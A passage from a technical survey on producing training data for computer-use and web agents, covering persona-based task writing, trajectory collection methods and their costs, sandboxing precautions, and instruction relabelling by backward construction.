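Writing tasks on behalf of a *persona*, an imaginary user with a job and interests, can supply a reason for each task, which style rules don't. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, had a model invent 250 personas, each with three skills, three interests and a short biography. For each persona, a model then explored six WebArena sites in that role and wrote two tasks per exploration, for 3,000 in all. These tasks came from exploring the sites, not from documents, but a persona would be easy to add to a prompt that contains a manual page.

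Lù and Reddy also adapted the guidelines that WebArena's human task writers had followed. Under these guidelines, a goal should take several actions, such as posting a greeting on a science forum instead of just clicking on the forum. Each task comes with a hint describing success. The judge sees the hint but the agent doesn't, so the hint can include details that the instruction leaves out, much like CUA-Gym's context.

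The personas clearly affect the subject matter of the tasks. Liam O'Connor, a graphic designer who likes street art, wants to find a forum post about urban exploration and reply about "texture and grit". Dr. Fatima Al-Rashidi, a biomedical researcher, wants a laboratory notebook from the shop. It is less clear that personas lead to tasks that use different functions. To show the benefit, Lù and Reddy contrast a data scientist who creates a GitLab repository for a machine learning project with a designer who uploads files to a new repository. Both need a new repository, so part of the variety is in the names. A persona also can't make a model write about a function that isn't on the page.

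No experiment has isolated the benefit of Lù and Reddy's personas, and they acknowledge that they never ran their pipeline without personas. The full pipeline raised a nine-billion-parameter model's score on WebArena from 31.0% to 41.5%. In one passage, Lù and Reddy credit personas with part of this gain, citing a comparison in which one set of 600 examples gave 37.8% and another set of 600 gave 35.4%. But both sets came from tasks written for personas, and they differed only in whether the judge had seen the hints.

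The prompt can also include sample requests. CUA-Gym's prompt does this with good and bad instructions, although they look like the researchers' own idea of how users write. Real requests, such as the Bing queries behind *Large Action Models*, would better show the model how much people leave out. The model might also copy the subjects of the samples, so it would make sense to change them from page to page. Like personas, this approach is untested, and both are cheap enough to try on a few hundred tasks first.

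### Settings to choose

The number of tasks per page should depend on how much the page covers. One or two are enough for a manual section about a single function, while a long tutorial may support more. It is better to set a maximum than a quota, and to let the model return no tasks. Asking for more tasks than an agent can attempt does little harm, because writing tasks takes less compute than attempting them, and a surplus lets the practitioner choose which ones to run. At three per document, Su and colleagues would have had nearly twenty instructions for every trajectory they report for OSWorld.

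The same reasoning favours a strong model as the writer. Wang and colleagues report total model fees of about 11 cents per accepted task, compared with 32 cents for the virtual machines. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MAGE used GPT-5.4, though MAGE's agents were far smaller. None of these groups reports comparing different writer models on the same pages, so the argument for a strong model is based on cost and common sense. If the manual relies on screenshots, the writer must also be able to read images.

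Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, so the same prompt produces almost the same tasks each time. Su and colleagues used zero throughout, which suits a single pass over thousands of different documents. CUA-Gym's default is 1.0, which makes more sense for a system that returns to the same functions many times. Higher temperatures may produce more invented details, so a practitioner who wants several different tasks from one page could keep the temperature low and change the persona or the sample requests instead.

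The last choice is whether to ask for a plan along with the task. In MAGE, the model writes the plan in the same response as the task, with the page still in its context. The method can then go in the plan instead of the instruction, and working out the steps may expose a task that can't be done. Learn-by-Interact omits the plan and relies on a strong agent to work out the steps.

A plan is most useful to a weak agent that would rarely succeed without one. But the model writes the plan without seeing the live program, so the plan can be wrong. Yoon and colleagues checked 47 plans for OSWorld's Calc tasks that a different model had written from the manual and the first screenshot, and only 34 followed a valid procedure.

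An agent that always practises with a plan may also come to depend on one. On the Calc tasks, MAGE's training raised UI-TARS's score by 8.5 percentage points when UI-TARS had a plan, but by only 0.4 points when it had none. This is weak evidence because the Calc test is small. Still, an agent meant to work without plans should probably do some of its practice without them.

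## Carrying out the tasks to collect trajectories

Training on a task requires a record of an attempt at it, and there are four ways to get one. An agent can attempt the task in the real software with only the instruction, or with a tutorial or plan to follow as well. A model can write the whole attempt as text without running any software. Or an agent can attempt the task while a second model simulates the software's response to each action.

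### Unaided attempts

Learn-by-Interact collects trajectories by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the tasks unaided. The system resets the environment before each task.

The method needs no preparation, but a weak agent fails most tasks. Given no examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 12.4% of the tasks in OSWorld and 8.4% of those in Spider2-V, a benchmark of data-engineering software. Tasks generated from help pages may be easier, but a failed attempt still costs money. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes many model calls but don't say what it costs.

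Their counts also leave a large gap, and not only for OSWorld. Three tasks from each document should have led to far more attempts than they list:

| Benchmark | Documents | Tasks, at three per document | Raw trajectories | Trajectories per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 6,464 | 19,392 | 4,568 | 24 |
| WebArena | 3,578 | 10,734 | 3,967 | 37 |
| OSWorld | 7,362 | 22,086 | 1,125 | 5 |
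| Spider2-V | 11,231 | 33,693 | 1,226 | 4 |

They don't explain the difference. In their pseudocode, the agent attempts every task before any filtering. They may have attempted only a sample, removed repetitive tasks or discarded runs that crashed. The gap is widest for the two benchmarks that run on a full desktop, where attempts are slow, so sampling to save time is a reasonable guess. The reason matters for budgeting, because if they discarded most of their OSWorld runs, each trajectory they kept took up to twenty attempts instead of one.

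Unaided attempts are more attractive with newer models. In a comparison that Yoon and colleagues published, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62.7% of the OSWorld tasks for five desktop programs, though this is not strictly comparable with the 12.4% for the whole benchmark. *AgentOmnia* (2026), which describes a way to train agents for many kinds of application, treats direct attempts by leading models as often enough for simple tasks and adds task-specific guidance for complex ones. A better agent is worth paying somewhat more for, since Lù and Reddy found that the quality of the model producing the trajectories mattered more than any other factor they studied.

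### Following a tutorial

An agent that often fails on its own may succeed if it can read the steps. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *AgentTrek*, built a pipeline around this idea:

1. They started with RedPajama, an open collection of web text. A filter based on keywords, length and web addresses cut 20.8 billion entries to 68.8 million.
2. GPT-4o mini labelled 90,000 of these as tutorials or not. A fastText classifier trained on the labels then picked out 18.8 million likely tutorials.
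3. GPT-4o mini rewrote tutorials into a standard form, with the web address where the task takes place, a one-sentence task, any prerequisites, numbered steps and the expected result.
4. GPT-4o followed the steps in a real browser on live websites, which Xu and colleagues call *guided replay*. It worked mainly from the accessibility tree, in which every element has a number, and acted with commands such as `click('119')`. The system saved the screenshots, page contents, actions and written reasoning.
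5. GPT-4o also served as the judge. It read the task, the actions and the reasoning, and decided whether the attempt had succeeded.

The pipeline used 23,430 tutorials, about one in 800 of the likely tutorials. It produced 10,398 successful trajectories on 127 websites, with an average of 12.1 steps. One passage of the paper instead gives "nearly 5,000" verified trajectories, which is probably left over from an earlier draft.

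Xu and colleagues calculate the price from four figures. Rewriting costs $0.886 per 1,000 tutorials, of which 27.5% concern websites. Replay costs $215.359 per 1,000 attempts and judging $3.104, and 39.9% of attempts succeed. In dollars per 1,000 verified trajectories, that gives:

$$\frac{0.886}{0.275} + \frac{215.359 + 3.104}{0.399} = 550.75$$

Yoon and colleagues put the total cost of AgentTrek's 10,398 trajectories at $5,727. The AgentTrek paper does not give this total, but it follows from the paper's price of 55 cents per trajectory. The total is only approximate, because the counts imply that 44% of attempts succeeded, which would lower the price to about 50 cents. It also leaves out the cost of labelling the 90,000 entries and of the machines that ran the browsers.

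Replay accounts for almost all the spending, so the cost of each successful trajectory depends largely on the success rate. Xu and colleagues tested an agent on 400 tasks with and without the tutorial's steps. It succeeded on 208 (52%) with the steps and 63 (16%) with only the goal. If an attempt costs the same either way, a success costs about 42 cents with the steps and $1.39 without them. Some of the benefit comes from the web address, which saves the agent from having to find the right page. The steps also lead it through menus it might not otherwise open.

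Guidance fails when the tutorial is out of date. One tutorial was about reserving a table at a Boston restaurant for April 22. The agent followed it in October 2024, decided that it needed April 2024, and spent the rest of the attempt looking for a button to move the calendar back.

The finished records also contain help that the trained agent won't have. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which covers agents that call functions, uses a similar replay with a guide drawn from an earlier exploratory run. Its pipeline replaces the prompt containing the guide before turning the 13,824 accepted attempts into training data. Replacing the prompt may not be enough if the agent's reasoning mentions the guide. In the restaurant attempt, the agent explains that it must enter "Boston" "as per Step 2 of the instructions". A model trained on this sentence without the tutorial would learn to cite instructions it had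 never received.

### Practising with a plan

AgentTrek discards failed attempts, whereas MAGE uses them too. In MAGE, the small agent being trained gets the plan in its prompt and up to 50 steps per attempt. It is meant to try each task five times, but some main tasks get fewer attempts because the setup failed. EvoCUA, the eight-billion-parameter agent, makes all its attempts before any training, while UI-TARS makes three, trains on them, and then makes two more. For Calc, five attempts at each of the 194 setup tasks and 228 main tasks would have produced 2,110 trajectories, but Yoon and colleagues report 1,665. GPT-5.4 judges the attempts, and its verdicts are sometimes wrong.

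| Program | Trajectories | Average steps | Success in training | Chance that five attempts get the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calc | 1,665 | 29.7 | 52% | 6% |
| Impress | 609 | 30.7 | 48% | 6% |
| Writer | 710 | 28.5 | 47% | 7% |
| GIMP | 536 | 35.7 | 35% | 12% |
| Slack | 339 | 35.3 | 31% | 16% |
| VS Code | 1,417 | 40.5 | 22% | 29% |

The last column, calculated from the success rates, matters because MAGE scores attempts at the same task against each other. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0. The training step then converts each reward $R_i$ into an *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the attempt was than the group's average:

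$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose two of the five attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each success has an advantage of about +1.2 and each failure about −0.8. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

MAGE drops a group whose rewards are all the same, because every difference from the mean is then zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of five identical verdicts is:

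$$p^5 + (1-p)^5$$

The chance that all five attempts fail is about 9% at $p = 0.39$, the average success rate over the six programs, and 77% at $p = 0.05$. On a hard task, the agent will usually make five long attempts and learn nothing from them. For UI-TARS's initial round of three attempts, the chances of failure are higher, at 29% and 86%.

The 9% figure is too low because a program's average success rate hides differences between tasks. If the agent always fails at half the tasks and usually succeeds at the rest, far more groups will be useless. MAGE gives successes a bonus of up to 0.1 for finishing in fewer steps, so the agent can still learn to be quicker from a group of five successes. Failures get no such bonus, so groups of five failures are the main source of waste.

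A plan helps by moving hard tasks out of that range. Yoon and colleagues don't report practice attempts without plans, but they tested the untrained UI-TARS on OSWorld's Calc tasks, where it solved 14.5% without a plan and 25.5% with one. At those rates, the chance of a useless group falls from 46% to 23%. The 25.5% comes from a single run on 47 tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but any real increase in a low success rate will help. On tasks that the agent can already do half the time, a plan adds little to what the agent can learn from the group.

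Adapting UI-TARS to Calc, Impress, Writer, GIMP and Slack took an average of $37.83 in API fees and 46.6 hours on three H100s, which are high-end AI processors, per program. Attempting the tasks took 36.7 of those hours and training took 9.9. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per H100, the machine time would cost about $280 per program, more than the API fees. Adapting it to VS Code took $91.25 in API fees and 108 hours on six consumer graphics cards.

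### Writing the attempt from the text

Some tasks are hard to attempt at all. *Synatra* (Ou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of cancelling a PayPal order, which requires a real account with a subscription history. *Activity Frames* (2026), a method for recording people's on-screen routines, points out more generally that generated trajectories exist only where the agent can finish the task, so routines behind a login are underrepresented.

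Synatra avoids the problem by generating trajectories without carrying out the tasks. Ou and colleagues selected about 25,000 wikiHow articles about using a computer or phone. For each article, a model invents a specific situation and rewrites the advice as a list of actions. In the PayPal example, the user types "Amazon Prime" into a search bar and then clicks on a payment to Amazon. Given two consecutive actions from the list, the model then writes the web page that would appear between them and tags the element the user clicks next. In this example, the page must show the search bar already filled in and a list with the Amazon payment.

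These examples have real procedures and invented pages. Ou and colleagues also made the opposite kind, in which the model receives a real page from a web archive and invents a task, the actions that led to the page, and the next action. A model trained on a mixture of the two did better than models trained on the same number of examples of either kind alone. This suggests that accurate pages and accurate procedures contribute different useful information.

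Synatra's full set has 99,920 examples at 3.1 cents each. Each example is a single step and costs about a third as much as a human step. Ou and colleagues put the cost at about 3% of that of human demonstrations, which is misleading because the human price they quote, 80 cents, is for a whole trajectory. They split about 1,000 such trajectories into 9,000 steps, so each human step cost roughly nine cents.

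GEM, from Xu, Li and colleagues (a different team from AgentTrek's), generates entire conversations in which an assistant calls functions. A model first extracts the steps from a passage describing a procedure and invents functions that could carry them out. GLM-4.6 then writes the user's requests, the assistant's replies, the function calls and their results in a single pass. Another pass makes the requests more ambiguous and the chains of calls longer. After rule-based checks, a judge model discards conversations in which the assistant made up a value for a call, such as an order number that the user never gave.

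The team made 10,000 trajectories this way, then trained an eight-billion-parameter model to turn a passage directly into a trajectory, which cut the cost further. Training on the 10,000 trajectories raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a test of multi-turn function calling from 28.4% to 44.9%, so data with invented results can still be useful for training.

When a model writes trajectories without running the software, the main risk is that nothing corrects its mistakes. If it has the wrong menu for a button, it will write a page that shows the button in that menu. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026), which generates records of how software projects might have been written, also warns of extensive hallucination in trajectories produced without a real environment. GEM asks for errors and recoveries in its conversations, but the same model makes up both the errors and the fixes.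 Trajectories written this way are acceptable for teaching general habits, such as asking for a missing detail, but not for teaching the menus of a particular program.

### A model in place of the software

A compromise is to separate the agent from the model that makes up the results, so that the agent must respond to outputs it didn't write. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) did this with a system called SimSAT. SimSAT starts from the names of twelve domains, such as travel and finance, instead of documents. Models invented 65 applications with 1,062 functions and wrote tasks for them.

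GLM-5.1 acted as both the agent, which worked on the task one step at a time, and the simulator, which stood in for the software. For each call, the simulator received the function's specification, the values in the call, the task, the earlier calls to the same application and the details of an imaginary user. In one task, the user wants everything over $20 removed from a food-delivery cart. The simulator makes up a cart with five items. The agent removes the ribeye and the salmon and requests the cart again, and the simulator returns the other three items with a new total.

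A program checks the format of each call and response, and a judge model checks that the response fits what came before. The simulator gets several chances to correct a faulty response. Another judge then evaluates the completed attempt three times, and the majority verdict decides whether to accept it. Of the 25,729 tasks, 13,506 (about half) ended in an accepted trajectory.

Lee and colleagues used a different model to check whether 26,716 simulated responses from accepted trajectories were valid, and 96.0% passed. The pass rate was lower, at 88.7%, on 469 requests for information that an earlier action had changed. The trajectories averaged about 27 calls, so a 4% error rate means roughly one faulty response per trajectory on average.

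The errors seem to do limited harm to general skills. Lee and colleagues repeated the process with a simulator that had no access to earlier calls, so an item removed from the cart might reappear. Before training, a nine-billion-parameter model scored 25.2% on the standard tasks of AppWorld, a test with unfamiliar applications. It scored 58.7% after training on data from the simulator without memory and 74.5% after training on data from the full simulator. The simulator without memory therefore produced about two thirds of the gain achieved with the full one.

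Lee and colleagues tested SimSAT only on function calls. The functions' specifications resemble the reference pages that many companies publish for developers, so real documentation could probably replace the invented specifications. A simulator would still have only the information on the page, and for a desktop program it would also have to produce believable screens. *Agent World Model* (2026) offers a more reliable alternative for function calls, in which models write 1,000 practice environments as working code with databases. Removing an item changes the database, so the item stays removed.

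### Prices per action

SimSAT's trajectories cost 54 cents each to generate and filter, almost the same as AgentTrek's. The savings are in not having to build and fill 65 applications. Dividing each price by the number of actions makes the comparison fairer:

| Source | Unit | Price per unit | Price per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations quoted in Synatra | Trajectory, about 9 actions | 80 cents | 8.9 cents |
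| AgentTrek | Verified trajectory, about 12 actions | 55 cents | 4.6 cents |
| Synatra | One action | 3.1 cents | 3.1 cents |
| SimSAT | Verified trajectory, about 27 function calls | 54 cents | 2.0 cents |

The actions vary in difficulty and the model prices come from different years, so small differences in cost mean little. Still, the differences are modest enough that cost alone is a weak reason to give up real software. A better reason is that the software is unavailable, requires private accounts, or would let an agent do damage.

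### Precautions for real software

With a current date, the agent in AgentTrek's restaurant task could have reserved a real table that nobody meant to use. Under the judge's prompt, an attempt to post a review passes if the agent has written the review and reached the final button. This rule avoids rewarding the agent for publishing fake reviews, but it only affects the scoring, so an agent that clicks the button will still publish one.

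Yoon and colleagues recommend that deployed agents of this kind have restricted permissions, log their actions, and get the user's confirmation before sensitive actions. Restricted permissions and logs are just as useful during data collection, but confirmation is impractical when one program requires over a thousand attempts. The setup itself therefore has to make harmful actions impossible. Telling the agent in its prompt to be careful is not enough, since the data is being collected partly because the agent makes mistakes.

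Tasks that send messages should run in a separate workspace whose only members are test accounts. Tasks that make purchases should use a self-hosted shop like WebArena's or a payment system in test mode, with no real card on the account. Tasks that change account settings should use disposable accounts that share no password or recovery address with a real one. The machine running each task should be able to reach only the sites that the task needs.

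Repeated attempts at a task can interfere with each other. Five attempts at sending a message can send five messages, or an agent on its third attempt may find the message already there and stop. Restoring the virtual machine doesn't solve this for a service like Slack, which keeps messages on its own servers. The operator has to delete them or start with a new workspace. Records from such services can also identify the account holder, so Yoon and colleagues plan to remove account details before releasing their Slack trajectories.

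Where no safe copy exists, the system can block the final click and end the attempt there. The instruction then has to match the actions the agent completed. For example, an instruction to post a review should become an instruction to draft one, because otherwise training on the record would teach the agent to stop before posting.

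## Rewriting the instruction to match what the agent did

When the operator has blocked the final click, changing "post a review" to "draft a review" makes the instruction match what the agent did. Mismatches come far more often from the agent's own mistakes, and Su and colleagues designed Learn-by-Interact to handle these. Training on mismatched pairs would teach an agent to answer one request with the actions for another. A developer can discard these pairs, or keep the actions and write a new instruction that they fulfil.

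### Two earlier versions of the idea

Researchers in reinforcement learning have relabelled failures since at least 2017, when Andrychowicz and colleagues published Hindsight Experience Replay. When an agent pursues a goal $g$ but produces a trajectory $\tau$ that misses it, the method replaces $g$ with a goal $g'$ that the trajectory did reach, and the pair $(g', \tau)$ becomes a successful example (summarised in *BAGEL*, Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024). If a robot arm pushes a block to the wrong spot, for instance, training can treat that spot as the target.

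In the original method, a goal is a state of the environment, so the state that the agent reached can serve as the new goal. A software agent's goal is a sentence, so a new one has to be written. Earlier attempts usually captioned only the final observation. This is often not enough for software, since a screenshot of an empty inbox doesn't show whether the agent archived the messages or deleted them. BAGEL's labelling model therefore reads the whole trajectory, as Learn-by-Interact's does.

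The other precursor, *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), took passages of ordinary text from web pages and had a model write the instruction that each passage would answer. The name comes from machine translation, where a model produces a source sentence to match a given sentence in the target language. Li and colleagues first trained a model on 3,200 human examples to predict the instruction from the answer, then applied it to 502,133 passages. A second model, trained on the same examples to predict the answer from the instruction, scored the pairs out of five, and 41,821 of them reached at least 4.5 in the final round.

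Training on more pairs made the model better at following instructions only when the pairs were selected for high scores.

A person wrote the web passage for readers, so it may well be a good answer to some question, whereas a failed run comes from an agent that made mistakes. Rewriting the instruction makes it match the run but doesn't improve the agent's actions.

### Backward construction step by step

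Su and colleagues' procedure goes as follows:

1. Take the full record of a run, $T = (o_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_n, o_n)$, without its original instruction.
2. Choose an observation $o_i$ and a later one $o_j$, and cut out everything from one to the other. The result is a *sub-trajectory*, which may be the whole run or a single action with the screens before and after it.
3. Show the sub-trajectory to a model and ask for a new instruction, using the two prompts described below.
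4. Store the new instruction with the sub-trajectory as a training example.
5. Repeat for every possible $i$ and $j$, then pass the examples to a filter.

Both prompts list the observations and actions in order. For one, the model has to write "a reasonable task instruction that is completed by the trajectory". For the other, it has to summarise each observation and what changed after each action. In the published examples, adding the words "Replicate the following" turns this summary into an instruction.

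A run of $n$ actions has $n+1$ observations, and every pair of observations marks off one sub-trajectory. The number of sub-trajectories is therefore:

$$\binom{n+1}{2} = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

Counting by length gives the same answer. A run of 13 actions contains 13 sub-trajectories with one action, 12 with two, and so on down to one with all 13, which makes 91 in total. The three-action GIMP example has six. Using both prompts on every sub-trajectory would double these numbers.

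The published pseudocode contains an indexing error. Read as Python, its slice `T[i:j]` stops just before the last observation, so the labelling model would not receive the result of the final action. The written definition includes that observation, and an implementation can match it by using `T[i:j+1]`.

Su and colleagues report far fewer than 91 examples per run. Their 3,967 WebArena trajectories gave 32,319 examples before filtering, about eight each. If they labelled every sub-trajectory once, their runs averaged fewer than four actions. That is possible, since some WebArena tasks take only a click or two, but Su and colleagues may instead have labelled only a sample of the sub-trajectories.

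### The BigQuery run

The run in which the agent was supposed to upload a CSV file from Google Drive has 13 actions. Su and colleagues print five of the instructions that came out of it:

| Part of the run | What the agent did | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | Opened the dataset "demo" | When is dataset "demo" created? |
| Action 2 | Clicked the button to create a table | "Replicate the following", then about 200 words describing the two screens |
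| Actions 5 to 8 | Browsed to a file and selected it | Use test.csv, from the Cloud Storage bucket test-1616, as the source for the table |
| Actions 9 and 10 | Named the table "test" | Another long description to replicate |
| Actions 1 to 13 | Created a table from the file | Link CSV file in Google Cloud Storage to BigQuery |

The instruction for the full run is good. It replaces Drive with Cloud Storage, where the agent had looked for the file. It also replaces "upload" with "link", which is more accurate because the agent chose what BigQuery calls an external table, which leaves the data in the original file.

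The instruction for actions 5 to 8 may be even more useful because it names the file and the bucket, has one clear result, and would be part of many larger tasks.

The question about the dataset's creation date is trivial, since one double-click opens the page that shows it. The record also doesn't match the question, because it ends when the page opens and the agent never gives the date. No user would type the 200-word description of a single click. At best, a model could learn from it what the button does.

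None of the 91 sub-trajectories shows how to upload a file from Drive, so the agent still has no example of the task that the help page suggested. Rewriting instructions can only produce training examples of things the agent already does, on purpose or by accident.

Short sub-trajectories can still be valuable training data. Su and colleagues sorted their examples by length and trained Codestral on 200 million tokens from each group. The model scored 13.5% on WebArena after training on sub-trajectories of fewer than five steps, 12.6% with five to nine steps, and 10.6% with ten or more. A mixture of all three lengths gave 15.4%. The researchers suggest that short sequences work well because they recur as steps in many other tasks.

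### How much of the gain comes from rewriting

To measure the effect of backward construction, Su and colleagues also trained models on the original pairs, in which each full trajectory keeps the instruction that the agent received:

| Model and test | Untrained | Original pairs | Backward construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral-22B, WebArena | 4.7% | 10.2% | 24.2% |
| Codestral-22B, OSWorld | 2.2% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
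| Codegemma-7B, WebArena | 3.3% | 6.2% | 14.6% |
| Codegemma-7B, OSWorld | 0.0% | 1.4% | 6.5% |

Backward construction at least doubled the score in every row, but the two training sets were almost certainly different sizes. Each run gives at most one original pair, so WebArena had no more than 3,967, and the filter presumably removed some. The rewritten set had 10,456 examples after filtering. Su and colleagues don't mention matching the sizes, so the gain may come partly from more data as well as from better instructions.

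Codestral scored 15.4% with 200 million tokens of rewritten examples of all lengths and 24.2% with the main set. Su and colleagues describe no difference between the two sets other than the size limit, so the amount of data may account for almost nine points.

The experiments with examples in the prompt give a fairer comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.8% on WebArena with no examples, 39.2% when it could draw on the original pairs, and 43.2% with 5,000 rewritten examples. There were at most 3,967 original pairs, not many fewer than the rewritten ones, which suggests that rewriting helps beyond adding more examples. This isn't conclusive, because the filter may have left far fewer original pairs.

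A developer may not care how much of the gain comes from each source, since the extra examples come from runs that have already taken place. But producing these examples requires a model call for every sub-trajectory, and long sub-trajectories contain many screens.

The figures above come from the preprint, and some of them differ in the conference version. There, Su and colleagues report 10,734 raw WebArena trajectories and 109,276 filtered examples, and Codestral reaches 27.8% instead of 24.2%. The score for the original pairs is 10.2% in both versions. The OSWorld scores after training are also identical, although the conference version reports almost nine times as many filtered examples for that benchmark, so it is unclear which dataset produced them. The conference version has one trajectory for every generated task, so the large gap between tasks and trajectories in the preprint may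 reflect a smaller sample or a different way of counting rather than many discarded runs.

### Exploring first and labelling afterwards

Learn-by-Interact starts with a task from a document, so the agent at least sets out to do something useful. BAGEL, NNetNav and OS-Genesis start by exploring the software.

*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains the appeal of writing the instruction after the agent has acted. A model that has seen only a forum's front page may propose deleting the first post on a board, which may not be possible. A model that has seen only the front page of a code-hosting site similar to GitHub can't propose looking up Eric Bailey's contributions to a project called byteblaze, because his name appears only deep inside the site. An agent that has explored the site can find him, and an instruction that matches what the agent did there describes a task that can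 be done.

In BAGEL, an agent takes up to 15 actions with no instruction, and a model writes an instruction for the run. The agent then starts again and tries to follow that instruction. The labelling model describes the new run, and the cycle continues until a judge model accepts a pair or five rounds have passed. If $p_k(\tau)$ is the probability of getting trajectory $\tau$ after $k$ rounds, then:

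$$p_k(\tau) = \sum_{\tau', g'} p_{k-1}(\tau')\, p_{\text{label}}(g' \mid \tau')\, p_{\text{agent}}(\tau \mid g')$$

The first factor is the chance that the previous round produced trajectory $\tau'$. The second is the chance that the labelling model labels $\tau'$ with instruction $g'$, and the third is the chance that this instruction leads the agent to $\tau$. Aimless runs tend to disappear over the rounds, because few instructions would make an agent repeat them. Tasks that are difficult for the agent probably disappear too.

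The repetition helped on ten tasks from MiniWoB++, a collection of small artificial web pages. The agent scored an average of 46.8 out of 100 with no examples in its prompt, 53.0 with exploratory runs that a model had labelled once, and 61.0 with the full procedure. The examples sometimes lacked variety. Every example for the flight-booking page involved a flight in December.

NNetNav's agent explores while playing an imaginary user. After every four actions, a model labels the run so far and a judge decides whether the label fits. If it fits, the system stores it with the run and lets the agent continue, up to 40 actions. Otherwise, the system abandons the run. The reasoning is that a complex task consists of smaller ones, so a run that has achieved nothing describable is unlikely to become a good example later. The system abandoned more than 60% of the WebArena runs within about 16 actions.

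Murty and colleagues recognised that exploratory actions might be a poor way to carry out an instruction that a model wrote later. They therefore had a model write, for every observation in each record, the action it would take to fulfil the new instruction. This can remove some of the aimless exploration. But the agent never performed the new actions, so the screen after each one still shows the result of the original action.

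A stronger model, Llama-3.1-70B, did all the exploring and labelling for a set of about 10,000 examples from 20 websites. For each example, the system also made two new attempts at the instruction and kept the best of the three trajectories. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 1.0% on WebArena before training and 16.3% after training on the WebArena part of the data.

*OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) explores the interface mostly with a script that clicks, types and scrolls. GPT-4o describes each action as a small task, such as "click the dropdown to display options". It then suggests a larger goal that the action might serve, such as "configure application settings". Nobody has carried out this goal yet, so GPT-4o attempts it from scratch. GPT-4o then uses a separate prompt to grade the attempt from 1 to 5.

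OS-Genesis keeps weak attempts but uses them less. If attempt $i$ has grade $R_i$, training samples it with probability:

$$P(i) = \frac{R_i}{\sum_k R_k}$$

An attempt with a grade of 1 therefore appears a fifth as often as one with a grade of 5. Sun and colleagues argue that even incomplete attempts contain useful exploration of the interface. On AndroidWorld, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 17.4% after training on this data and 9.8% after training on task-first data that included self-instruct tasks. AndroidWorld has just over a hundred tasks, so the difference is about nine tasks. The comparison method is a weak baseline because it generated its tasks from initial screenshots and some sample tasks, without documentation or exploration.

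| System | What happens first | What the model labels | Which actions enter the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-by-Interact | An agent attempts a task from a document | Parts of the run, including the whole | The original ones |
| BAGEL | An agent acts without a goal | The whole run, for up to five rounds | Those of the first run that the judge accepts with its label |
| NNetNav | An agent acts as an imaginary user | The run so far, after every four actions | Replacements written afterwards, or those of a fresh attempt |
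| OS-Genesis | A script works through the interface | Single actions, then larger goals they might serve | Those of a fresh attempt |

### What a new instruction cannot repair

A relabelled instruction describes what the agent did, which may not be something any user wants. BAGEL shows how this can limit an agent. On a set of questions about scientific papers, its generated examples were mostly requests for general descriptions, while the test questions were about particular numbers. No agent answered any test question correctly. On a search-engine page, the examples included searching for cats and opening the third page of results. The test tasks involved finding something like the ninth result, which requires knowing how many results fit on a page, and the improvement was only about five points. Starting from documents should reduce this problem, because even a failed attempt is close to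 something a user might need. But the cutting in backward construction brings some of the problem back, as the question about the creation date shows.

Rewriting the instruction does not remove unnecessary actions from a run. In one example from Learn-by-Interact, the task was to add up the first column of a spreadsheet. The agent opened the Tools menu, started and closed the Solver, and looked through two more menus before it clicked on a cell and typed the formula. The first six of its ten actions were unnecessary. The final result matched the instruction, so there was nothing to rewrite, but a model trained on the run would learn the unnecessary actions too. Learn-by-Interact's committee of judge models rejected this example.

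Shorter detours may remain in the training data. Murty and colleagues found that agents trained with NNetNav were good at using page elements and searching, but still went in loops and took redundant steps. Training on exploratory data is a plausible cause, although agents trained in other ways make the same mistakes.

The most serious fault is an instruction that overstates what the agent achieved. Both of Su and colleagues' prompts call the record "a trajectory to complete a task", which could lead the labelling model to treat the run as successful. Suppose the last click in the BigQuery run had produced a permission error in a corner of the screen. The model might still have written "Link CSV file in Google Cloud Storage to BigQuery", and the example would train an agent to stop before the job was done.

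BAGEL measured the harm from wrong pairs on two benchmarks and found much more on one than the other. On MiniWoB++, manually removing examples that didn't achieve their instructions raised the score by a further seven points, so the judge had let through errors that hurt performance. On ToolQA, a test in which an agent answers questions by calling databases and other tools, the researchers shuffled the examples in the prompt so that trajectories had the wrong instructions. The agent scored 41.4, compared with 42.2 for the correct pairs, probably because the examples served mainly to show what valid tool calls look like. Neither experiment involved training, where a wrong pair could do more lasting damage.

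### Performing the new task afresh

*Davinci-Tool* deals with wandering and overstated success by treating the first run only as a way to find a task. Its procedure for existing software has five steps:

1. A model explores from a saved starting state $s_0$, with more weight on tools that earlier runs have used little. The system records the final state $s_H$, or the information that the model found.
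2. A model writes a task that asks for this outcome without giving away the steps.
3. The system restores $s_0$.
4. An agent carries out the new task, with a guide drawn from the exploratory run.
5. The system keeps the new trajectory only if it recovers the outcome of the first run.

For tasks that change something, recovering the outcome means that the new final state $s'_H$ satisfies:

$$\phi(s'_H) = \phi(s_H)$$

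The function $\phi$ removes details that change from run to run and don't affect the task, such as timestamps and temporary identifiers. For tasks that ask for information, the answer must agree with what the first run found. Judge models then check the accepted trajectories for other faults.

In the BigQuery case, the system would write a task to link the file, delete the new table and have an agent start again. The agent would know to look for a file in Cloud Storage, so it would have no reason to pick the wrong source. If the first run had ended in an error, the system would have no new table to record and no basis for the task.

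Either the instruction has to specify every detail that the comparison of final states covers, or the developer has to write a more tolerant $\phi$ for each environment. For example, the exploratory agent named its table "test". If the new task doesn't mention a name, another agent could sensibly choose "sales", and a strict comparison would reject a correct attempt.

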